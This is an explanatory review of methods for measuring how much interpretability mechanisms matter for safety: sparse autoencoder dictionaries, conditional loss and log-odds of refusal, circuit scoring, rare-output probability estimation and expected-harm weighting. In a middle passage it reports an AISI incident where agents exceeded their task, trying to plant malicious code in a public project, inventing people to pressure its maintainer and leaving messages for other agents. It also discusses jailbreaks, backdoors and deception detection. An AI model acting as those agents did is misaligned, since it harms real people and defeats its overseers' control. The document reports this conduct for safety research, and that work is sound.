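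They ran the same search on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100–200 names in each group, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while elements that appeared rarely or never did not have one. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar in all four groups, slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

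| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Live features | Frequency for roughly an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a million tokens, as the trigger for mechanism B does, would have about an even chance of having a feature in the smallest SAE and a better chance in the largest. Rarity alone might not keep a dictionary of that size from representing it. But the rule comes from concepts with unambiguous one-word names. A request for help with a nerve agent has no such name, and an SAE might represent it with separate features for chemistry, weapons and requests.

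Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion live features for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the SAE's training text, the amount of text also has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so going from 12 million live features to a billion would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. Their test for dead features would also have to change, because it checks whether a feature becomes active in 10 million tokens. A feature for a once-in-a-billion concept has only a 1% chance of doing so, and the test would nearly always count it as dead.

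A combination of other features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Such combinations are good enough for reconstructing activations, but they make auditing harder, because someone reading features one at a time could overlook two harmless-looking features that together represent something dangerous.

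The three SAEs did contain features for lying, power-seeking and the production of bioweapons, but these subjects are common in general text. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into such features, because a model can know about lies without lying. A feature for the model deceiving its own users would be much harder to learn from the same training data, because web pages and books contain few or no examples of the model deceiving anyone.

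The SAEs' training data was also so similar to Sonnet's that Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two a concept had to be rare in for it to lack a feature. The boroughs suggest that the SAE is at least partly responsible, since Sonnet has learned all of them.

### What larger dictionaries do with the extra features

In Anthropic's sparse autoencoders of three sizes, the extra features in the larger two went partly to finer versions of concepts the smallest already had and partly to concepts it had missed. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The larger two also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

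Michaud, Gorton and McGrath describe how this division could go badly wrong. Some concepts vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its error on such a concept by using more features, each covering a shorter arc. When they trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss levelled off only after the SAEs had dozens of features.

Suppose a continuous concept occurs on one token in 100, and adding one more feature for it lowers the error on those tokens by 0.001. The average loss then falls by 0.00001. A perfect feature for a concept that occurs on one token in a million lowers the average loss by at most 0.000001, so the small improvement on the common concept reduces the loss at least ten times as much.

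In one simulation, the most common concept was continuous and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million features learned only about 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features went to the common one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. It depends on how quickly concept frequencies fall and on the shape of the continuous concepts inside real models, and nobody has measured either well. When the toy concept varied in strength as well as position, the loss levelled off early, so the problem may be small if real concepts are like that.

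*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares the features of SAEs trained on image models with labels on photographs. The SAE had no dedicated feature for birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few of the photographs, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed such a bird. The evidence on dictionary size was mixed. In one type of SAE, features matched labelled concepts best at 512 features and less well in larger dictionaries, while in another the match kept improving up to 2,048. These dictionaries are thousands of times smaller than Anthropic's, so the decline may not carry over to language models.

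### Training on chosen text

Another remedy is to train the SAE on text where the concept is more common. Suppose a physics concept occurs once in 100 million tokens of general text, and physics makes up one token in a thousand of that text. The concept then occurs once in 100,000 tokens of physics text. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE trained only on physics text would need about 100,000 live features to have an even chance of including the concept, instead of 100 million.

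Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this approach. They started from an existing SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. As a seed, they took 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They then searched OpenWebText, the general web collection on which the SAE had trained, for similar passages, and used the 13.9 million tokens they found to train the SAE further. They compared several ways of searching:

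- BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to unusual words.
- Dense retrieval turns each passage into a vector and picks those whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the seed's.
- TracIn picks passages that would change the SAE's weights in the same direction as the seed would. It is expensive, so Muhamed and colleagues first used BM25 or dense retrieval to reduce the collection to 1% and ran TracIn on the remainder.

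Muhamed and colleagues scored each SAE by splicing it into Gemma and measuring perplexity on 4.8 million tokens of physics papers, with the same number of active features for each SAE. The two versions with TracIn did best and were about equal, followed by dense retrieval and then BM25. An SAE trained further on all of OpenWebText did worst. The BM25 version and an SAE trained repeatedly on the seed itself both did poorly on physics questions and instructions, which are laid out differently from papers. In a second experiment, they expanded 4,072 tokens of toxic text to 5.25 million and got broadly similar results.

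To check whether the improvement extended to rare concepts, they listed the ten tokens each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE that used dense retrieval covered many more of the rare tokens, which were often physics terms. This test suits physics better than it would suit refusals, because rare concepts in physics tend to have rare names.

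O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, for two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Google's general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and recovered more of the loss. They found features for specific clinical ideas such as infectious mononucleosis, and argue that the field should prefer many narrow SAEs to ever larger general ones.

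About 94% of their examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and they put every example in the same format. Some of the advantage may therefore come from fitting one kind of document, which general-purpose SAEs were not trained to do.

Both methods need someone to choose the subject, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can't do. Muhamed and colleagues list detecting deception as a possible use of their method, but they tested it on physics, toxic text and biographies. A seed of passages about lying would presumably retrieve more passages about lying, such as crime novels and news reports. It is unclear whether an SAE trained on them would have a feature for a model lying to its user.

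### Tilting the average towards the worst cases

Even within physics text, an ordinary average favours the most common physics concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also replaced the average itself with a tilted objective:

tilted loss = (1/t) ln [ (1/N) Σ exp(t × Lᵢ) ]

Lᵢ is the SAE's usual loss on example i, N is the number of examples in a batch, and t is the tilt. When t is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As t grows, the largest loss dominates the sum and the result approaches the maximum.

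Suppose we test two SAEs on the same four examples. SAE P does well on three and badly on the fourth, with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. SAE Q is mediocre on all four, with losses of 2, 2, 2 and 3.

| Tilt t | SAE P (1, 1, 1, 5) | SAE Q (2, 2, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the mean) | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 4.86 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 4.99 | 2.99 |
| Infinite (the maximum) | 5.00 | 3.00 |

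P has the lower mean loss, but Q has the lower tilted loss at any tilt of 1 or more. Tilting also raises the influence of P's bad example on the next weight update, from 25% under the mean to 95% at a tilt of 1.

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion, which in practice means minimising the worst loss in each batch. On a toy model that writes children's stories, this lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. On physics text, the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens than dense retrieval alone. Their features were also easier to explain, in that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could describe a feature and then use the description to predict where it would be active better than it could for the other SAEs. Without the tilt, specialised SAEs were no easier to explain than the baseline.

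However, tilted features tend to be broader, so they are better for detecting a concept than for precisely controlling it. Perplexity was competitive only when the number of active features was within a certain range, and Muhamed and colleagues note that training can be slower and numerically unstable.

A more basic limit is that the tilt favours examples with a high loss, whatever the reason. A badly formatted web page may have a higher loss than a request for a nerve agent, and so get more weight. The tilt also acts only on examples in the batch. With the 4,096-token batches that Muhamed and colleagues used, something that occurs on one token in a million appears in about one batch in 244. Retrieval has to make the concept common enough before the tilt can do much for it.

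### The test on biographies

Muhamed and colleagues' best-known result is a 12.5-point gain on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, and recorded its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. The original classifier scored 24.4% on that group.

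They then used SHIFT, which finds the SAE features that the classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to the task, here the gender features. They compared general SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small model, with versions trained further on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies. They repeated the test with both kinds of SAE cut from 32,768 features to 4,096.

| SAE used to find the gender features | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
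|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-point difference between the first two rows shrinks to half a point after retraining. Specialising made a large and lasting difference only when the dictionary was small. The specialised SAEs in this test didn't use the tilt, so the result is no evidence for it. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start scored 91.9%.

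The test is weak evidence about rare concepts, because gender is one of the most common things that text conveys. It was also easier than it looked, because Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to switch off using data with correct labels for both gender and profession. Someone trying to remove a real hidden bias might not have such data. Sam Marks, who led the original work on SHIFT, later wrote that a simple method based on deleting words also does well on this task, which made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones.

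### Chat data and harmful intent

Marks was commenting on a 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They had tested SAEs on a task much closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). DeepMind had trained the published SAEs for its chat models on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs had therefore missed concepts specific to chat.

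They trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also trained the existing ones further on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, so they recommend further training, which takes less compute. But further training closed only about half the gap between SAE-based detectors and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples. The probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even with kinds of jailbreak it hadn't seen in training.

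A detector that could use about 20 SAE features fitted the training examples but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to test whether the SAEs had lost useful information. On unfamiliar data, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, and 0.039 lower after the further training on chat data. The SAEs therefore lost some of the useful information in the model's activations, and training on chat data closed only about a fifth of the gap.

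Rarity can't easily explain all of this. Smith and colleagues also made harmful intent more frequent in the chat data by adding the harmful requests used for the probes. They saw no significant difference beyond the noise between training runs. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or that the SAEs learn the relevant concepts only in a blurred form. In either case, a larger or more specialised dictionary might not help.

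They also cite Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour, and a study of biology misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage. SAEs did help them find mistakes in their data. For example, a feature for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. Overall, though, the results were disappointing enough that the team reduced its work on SAEs.

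### Averaging over features instead of tokens

Researchers often score each feature of an SAE by how easy it is to explain, then judge the SAE by the mean score. Smith and colleagues also warn that this average can be misleading. Suppose the model's activations have a few thousand dimensions. An SAE could use that many unreadable features to reconstruct the activations, then add a million features that each recognise one pair of words. Its mean score would be excellent because nearly all its features would be easy to explain, but it would explain almost nothing about the model.

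Their remedy is to weight each feature's score by how often the feature is active. Suppose an SAE has 100 unreadable features that each score 0.2 and are active on 10% of tokens, and 99,900 readable features that each score 0.8 and are active on 0.01% of tokens. The plain mean is 0.80 and the weighted mean is 0.50. The weighted mean better reflects a typical token, where about half the active features would be unreadable.

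This remedy gives rare concepts even less weight. If one of the 100,000 features recognised requests for nerve agents and was active on one token in a million, it would make up one part in 100,000 of the plain mean but only one part in 20 million of the weighted mean. An SAE could lose that feature, or learn a badly blurred version of it, without visibly changing either score. However, Smith and colleagues found that less frequently active features tended to be easier to explain in the SAEs they examined, so a researcher may have a fairly good chance of recognising a rare concept if an SAE does learn it.

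## How can a score be tied to one behaviour?

Averaging loss over all text dilutes a mechanism's effect with many unrelated tokens. A researcher who already has one behaviour in mind can avoid this by computing the loss only on text where that behaviour arises, or by using a more direct measure of the behaviour than loss. If the behaviour is too rare to observe, the researcher can try to estimate its probability.

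### Computing the loss only where the behaviour arises

Suppose a researcher collects n tokens on which the behaviour is at stake. The score is then

conditional importance = (1/n) × sum over those tokens of (loss with the mechanism removed − intact loss)

This score is the d in importance = f × d, without the frequency f. Mechanism B, the invented mechanism that starts a refusal on one token in a million, scores 5 nats instead of 0.000005. Mechanism A, which helps with commas, scores 0.05 nats on its own text. B's score is now 100 times A's, whereas averaging over all text made it 2,000 times smaller.

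Leaving out f is reasonable because it describes the evaluation text rather than the mechanism, and it can vary enormously between texts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (8%). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

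Such actions never occur in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Even within AISI's test, their frequency depended on the model. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

The 8% also depends on the test conditions. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

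The weakness of conditional loss is that someone has to know about the behaviour and collect cases of it. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, not looking for deception, and discovered it only because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. With AISI's transcripts and access to a model's internals, a researcher could now compute a conditional score for this kind of deception. But most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued belong to one sustained effort by one agent, so a mechanism that scored highly on them might have more to do with GitHub than with deceiving people.

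A high conditional score also doesn't show that a mechanism is specific to the behaviour. Zeroing the last MLP block of Gemma-7B, for example, would presumably ruin refusals along with everything else. Researchers therefore also need the score on ordinary text, where a specific mechanism should not score highly.

Another check is to add the mechanism's signal where it is normally absent. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to chat models' activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding a signal from a general-purpose part of the model would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

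### Measuring something closer to the behaviour

Even on well-chosen text, the loss depends on which token comes next. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.05, and removing a mechanism swaps the two probabilities. The loss on that token rises by 2.89 nats if the test text continues with "Sorry", but falls by the same amount if it continues with "Sure". In the second case, the refusal mechanism appears to make the model worse.

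The logit difference avoids this problem. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities, and

logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure") = ln [p("Sorry") / p("Sure")]

In the example it goes from 2.89 to −2.89, whatever the text says next. But it compares only two tokens, and a refusal can open in many ways. The log-odds of refusal cover them all:

log-odds = ln [P / (1 − P)]

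P is the total probability of the words that open a refusal. The table compares this measure with the other two for two invented cases. For simplicity, the KL divergence uses only two possible openings for the reply, a refusal or anything else.

| Probability that the reply opens with a refusal | Rise in loss on the opening | KL divergence | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.90 to 0.006 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
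| From 0.9999 to 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 4.6 |

All three measures show the first change, the effect of removing mechanism B. The second change hardly affects the loss or the KL divergence, yet it raises the share of replies that open with something other than a refusal from one in 10,000 to one in 100. For a service that handles many harmful requests, this seriously reduces safety. Loss can therefore underweight a safety-relevant change even on the token where the change happens, if the intact model was already almost certain to refuse.

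The log-odds measure only the opening of a reply, so they miss cases where a model apologises and then complies, or where a reasoning model decides late in its chain of thought. They also require a list of refusal openings, which differ between models. KL divergence needs no such list, but it counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to refusing.

### When the measures pick the wrong circuit

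Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used 14 tasks to test whether a circuit that does well on one of several measures actually preserves the behaviour. Four tasks used pretrained language models, which had to supply the right name in a sentence, complete a year so that it came after an earlier one, fill in Python documentation, or predict the letters of an acronym. The other ten used small, partly artificial models whose circuits were already known.

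For each task, they compared circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference (the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers), while replacing everything outside the circuit by resample, mean or zero ablation. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, for the year task, how often its answer was a valid year. They counted a failure whenever the circuit with the better score did worse on these new prompts.

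Some of the circuits were altered versions of known ones, and others came from four automated search methods. The table shows how often all three measures favoured the worse circuit of a pair, pooled across the three kinds of ablation.

| Circuits compared | Comparisons | All three measures wrong | Wrong by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, pretrained models | 151,605 | 5,809 (3.8%) | 2,378 |
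| Altered, artificial models | 467,958 | 14,864 (3.2%) | 6,851 |
| From automated search, pretrained models | 15,948 | 1,354 (8.5%) | 144 |
| From automated search, artificial models | 45,267 | 3,019 (6.7%) | 150 |

A single measure failed more often than all three used together. For circuits found by automated search in the pretrained models, with resample ablation, KL divergence failed on 18.0% of pairs, logit difference on 16.4% and probability difference on 17.6%. Changing the ablation method affected the failure rate more than changing the measure did. The failure rate of KL divergence rose to 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation.

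Many of these failures are small. Among altered circuits in the pretrained models, the typical failure with resample ablation lowered agreement with the intact model by 1 percentage point, about one prompt in 100, which could easily be noise. With zero ablation, it lowered agreement by 14 points. The comparison somewhat favours resample ablation because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure behaviour on the new prompts.

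They think the failures arise because ablation changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well by coping with the replacement signals. They tested this by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 lasting failures. In 96 cases, the better circuit then got the better score. This resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson described, and it suggests that scoring a refusal circuit by logit difference could still mislead a researcher, depending on how the rest of the model was ablated.

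None of the 14 tasks is a safety behaviour, so the failure rates for refusal or deception could be quite different. In 2025 Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which, according to Geng and colleagues, standardises tests of how well methods locate circuits and causal variables. A shared test makes methods easier to compare, but if it gave the wrong circuits high scores, researchers who tuned their methods to it would all make the same mistake.

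### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Conditional loss and log-odds both require examples. If the behaviour is so rare that no affordable sample contains one, a researcher could still score a mechanism by how much it changes the behaviour's estimated probability:

importance = ln (probability with the mechanism removed / probability in the intact model)

Research on estimating such probabilities has focused on intact models and hasn't produced this score, which would be usable only if the estimates were good enough.

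Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Python code, and asked how often the model's top prediction would be one particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with about 65,500 runs of the model.

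Their more successful approach was importance sampling:

1. Start with the probability p(x) of each input x.
2. Construct a second distribution, q(x), that favours inputs likely to produce the target token.
3. Draw inputs from q and record which ones produce the target.
4. Count each success as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and average over all the draws.

Suppose the target appears for one input in a million under p and one in 100 under q, and that each successful input is 10,000 times as likely under q. About 655 of the 65,500 draws from q succeed, and each counts as 1/10,000, so the average over all draws is one in a million. The same number of draws from p would have only about a 6% chance of producing the target at least once.

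One version of the method chooses each token of the input independently. Another takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. In one version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton record the model's last internal activation on ordinary inputs and split each one into two parts, one along a direction chosen for the target token and one containing everything else. They then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,500 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

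To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

error = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The formula penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. They also reported squared errors in the logarithm, which the last column below converts to a typical error as a multiple of the true value.

| Method, four-layer model | Average error | Typically wrong by a factor of |
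|---|---|---|
| Best fixed guess | 2.62 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 2.48 | 12 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.92 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 5 |

The best method is clearly better than guessing, but its fivefold error is large. If the errors before and after an ablation were independent, the ratio of the two estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of about 11, and only mechanisms with a much larger effect would stand out. Errors for the same behaviour probably cancel in part, so the factor may be smaller.

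These figures also overstate how accurate the methods are. Some estimates were zero, for which the error formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that those true probabilities would be unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, on the same models and inputs, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them.

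Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer QLD, so the best method depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, even when the true probabilities are known.

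Activation extrapolation might work even when nobody can find the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible. Importance sampling would fail, but one could still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A backdoor with a secret password poses a similar search problem.

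They also suggest a use against deceptive models. An auditor would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet after release, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. This would avoid a limit of reweighting ordinary text, which can't give weight to anything that never appears in it. The proposal goes far beyond their tests, which covered only single-token outputs, small models and inputs made of independently chosen tokens.

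### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

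Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this chance of a bad reply, which they call a query's elicitation probability, to forecast failures that a small test doesn't contain:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, where ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds.
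4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On the line through these two points, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, where p is the worst query's elicitation probability. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, although no query in the test exceeded about one in 10,000.

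Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average the forecast was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250).

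The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because these probabilities were much larger. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts and multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest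 probability any prompt would give the misaligned option were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude. Their forecasts of how often a prompt would make the model choose that option were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 11. A model's choice between two written options may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

Sampling many replies to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply down, as in importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, and periodically shift their sampling towards unfinished replies that look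 likely to end in the rare behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy, and studies what rare outputs look like as well as how often they occur.

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries after release resemble those in the test, and didn't study what happens when they don't. This is a major limitation for safety, because attackers adapt and people find new uses for models. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. AISI's mistaken prompts may have had a similar effect on its agents.

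### Behaviours that nobody listed

All these methods start from a behaviour that someone has named, so they can miss mechanisms that matter for behaviours no one has named. They can even miss a mechanism behind a closely related behaviour. Khindkar and Povarova found a direction for declining questions about the model itself that barely affected refusals of harmful requests, so a score based on harmful requests would rate that direction as almost irrelevant.

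AISI's test shows how hard it is to write a complete list of behaviours to score. AISI staff whose job is to test models for dangerous cyber abilities had not expected agents to invent people, or to leave messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. A list written before that week would probably have included writing malicious code but neither of these behaviours.

A behaviour score also covers only the parts a model has. If nobody trained a model to hold back in a new situation, it may have no mechanism for doing so. A researcher who ablates each part in turn will then find none whose removal makes the behaviour worse, and could mistake this for evidence that the behaviour isn't a problem. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

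## Can one scale rank mechanisms by their importance for safety?

One scale could rank mechanisms by their importance for safety, but only after someone decides how much worse one harm is than another, which no measurement of a model can settle. People want a common scale because research time is limited. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which applies interpretability tools to particular safety problems. Any of them might have to choose between studying a refusal direction and studying induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. A drop in refusal score and a rise in average loss are in different units, so they don't help with that choice.

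### Nats, effective compute and expected harm

Someone who ranks mechanisms in nats assumes that an extra nat of loss is equally bad on every token. Effective compute gives the same order, and assumes that a mechanism matters according to how much training its removal cancels out. Neither scale has a term for harm. Expected harm does:

expected harm = probability of the situation × change in behaviour × severity

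The probability is the share of conversations in which the situation arises. The change in behaviour is how much more or less often the model does the harmful thing in that situation after researchers remove the mechanism. Severity is how bad one instance of the harm is, as a multiple of some reference harm. The score is f × d again, with d measured in behaviour instead of loss and the product weighted by severity. If a mechanism matters in several situations, its score is the sum over all of them.

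To use this scale, people have to list the situations, estimate how often each one comes up and express every kind of harm in the same unit. They also have to accept that enough small harms add up to a large one, which not everyone does.

The formula works badly for general mechanisms. Removing induction heads would probably make a model worse at recognising requests it should refuse, which adds harm. It would also make the model worse at giving correct instructions to an attacker, which reduces harm. In a plain sum these effects cancel, as rises and falls in loss do in an average. Summing their absolute sizes avoids this, but then almost any general mechanism scores highly, because removing it disturbs the model's behaviour in every situation.

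### A ranking that depends on one number

Consider two invented mechanisms in a chat model. The first is a refusal mechanism. In one conversation in 1,000, someone makes an ordinary harmful request, such as for a phishing email, and removing the mechanism raises the share of these requests that the model helps with by 0.9. Let helping with one phishing email have a severity of 1. The score is

0.001 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.0009

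The other mechanism stores knowledge of how to make nerve agents. In one conversation in 100,000, someone who has already got round the model's refusals asks for this knowledge. Removing the mechanism lowers the share of these conversations in which the model gives usable help by 0.5. If the severity is s, the score is

0.00001 × 0.5 × s = 0.000005 × s

The refusal mechanism prevents harm and the chemistry mechanism enables it, so we compare the sizes of their effects. The chemistry mechanism ranks higher only if s is more than 180.

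Most people would say that helping to make a nerve agent is far more than 180 times worse than helping to write a phishing email, and this is clearly right if the help leads to an attack. But most people who ask how to make a nerve agent would never carry out an attack, so s has to be an average over everyone the model helps. Suppose a phishing email costs its victims $5 on average, and a nerve agent attack kills 1,000 people. Then s depends on how often help leads to an attack and how much money people would count as equivalent to a life.

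| Chance that help leads to an attack | Value placed on a life | Severity s | Chemistry score | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $10 million | 20 | 0.0001 | Refusal |
| 1 in 10 million | $2 million | 40 | 0.0002 | Refusal |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | 200 | 0.001 | Chemistry |
| 1 in 1 million | $2 million | 400 | 0.002 | Chemistry |

The two middle rows differ only in the value placed on a life, so two people could agree on every fact about the model, its users and the weapon and still rank the mechanisms in opposite orders. The chance of an attack is a factual question, but we could not answer it by testing a language model.

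The other factors are uncertain too. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful replies were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If the probability of the nerve-agent conversation were off by that much, the break-even severity could be anywhere from 3.6 to 9,000.

The example also assumes that refusals have already failed in the nerve-agent conversations. If they still blocked nine requests in ten, removing the chemistry mechanism would change behaviour by only 0.05, while removing the refusal mechanism would change it by 0.45. The refusal mechanism would then rank first whatever the value of s. For an open-weight model, the original assumption is the realistic one, because anyone with the weights can remove refusal. The ranking of the two mechanisms can therefore reverse when a developer publishes the weights.

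### Why have a single scale at all?

People set priorities even without an explicit scale. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the technique "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment" (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). This is a judgement about relative importance, but it has no explicit weights for a critic to dispute. If it were a formula, a critic could say which factor is wrong and by how much. Average loss also has weights, but people rarely defend them as a judgement about harm.

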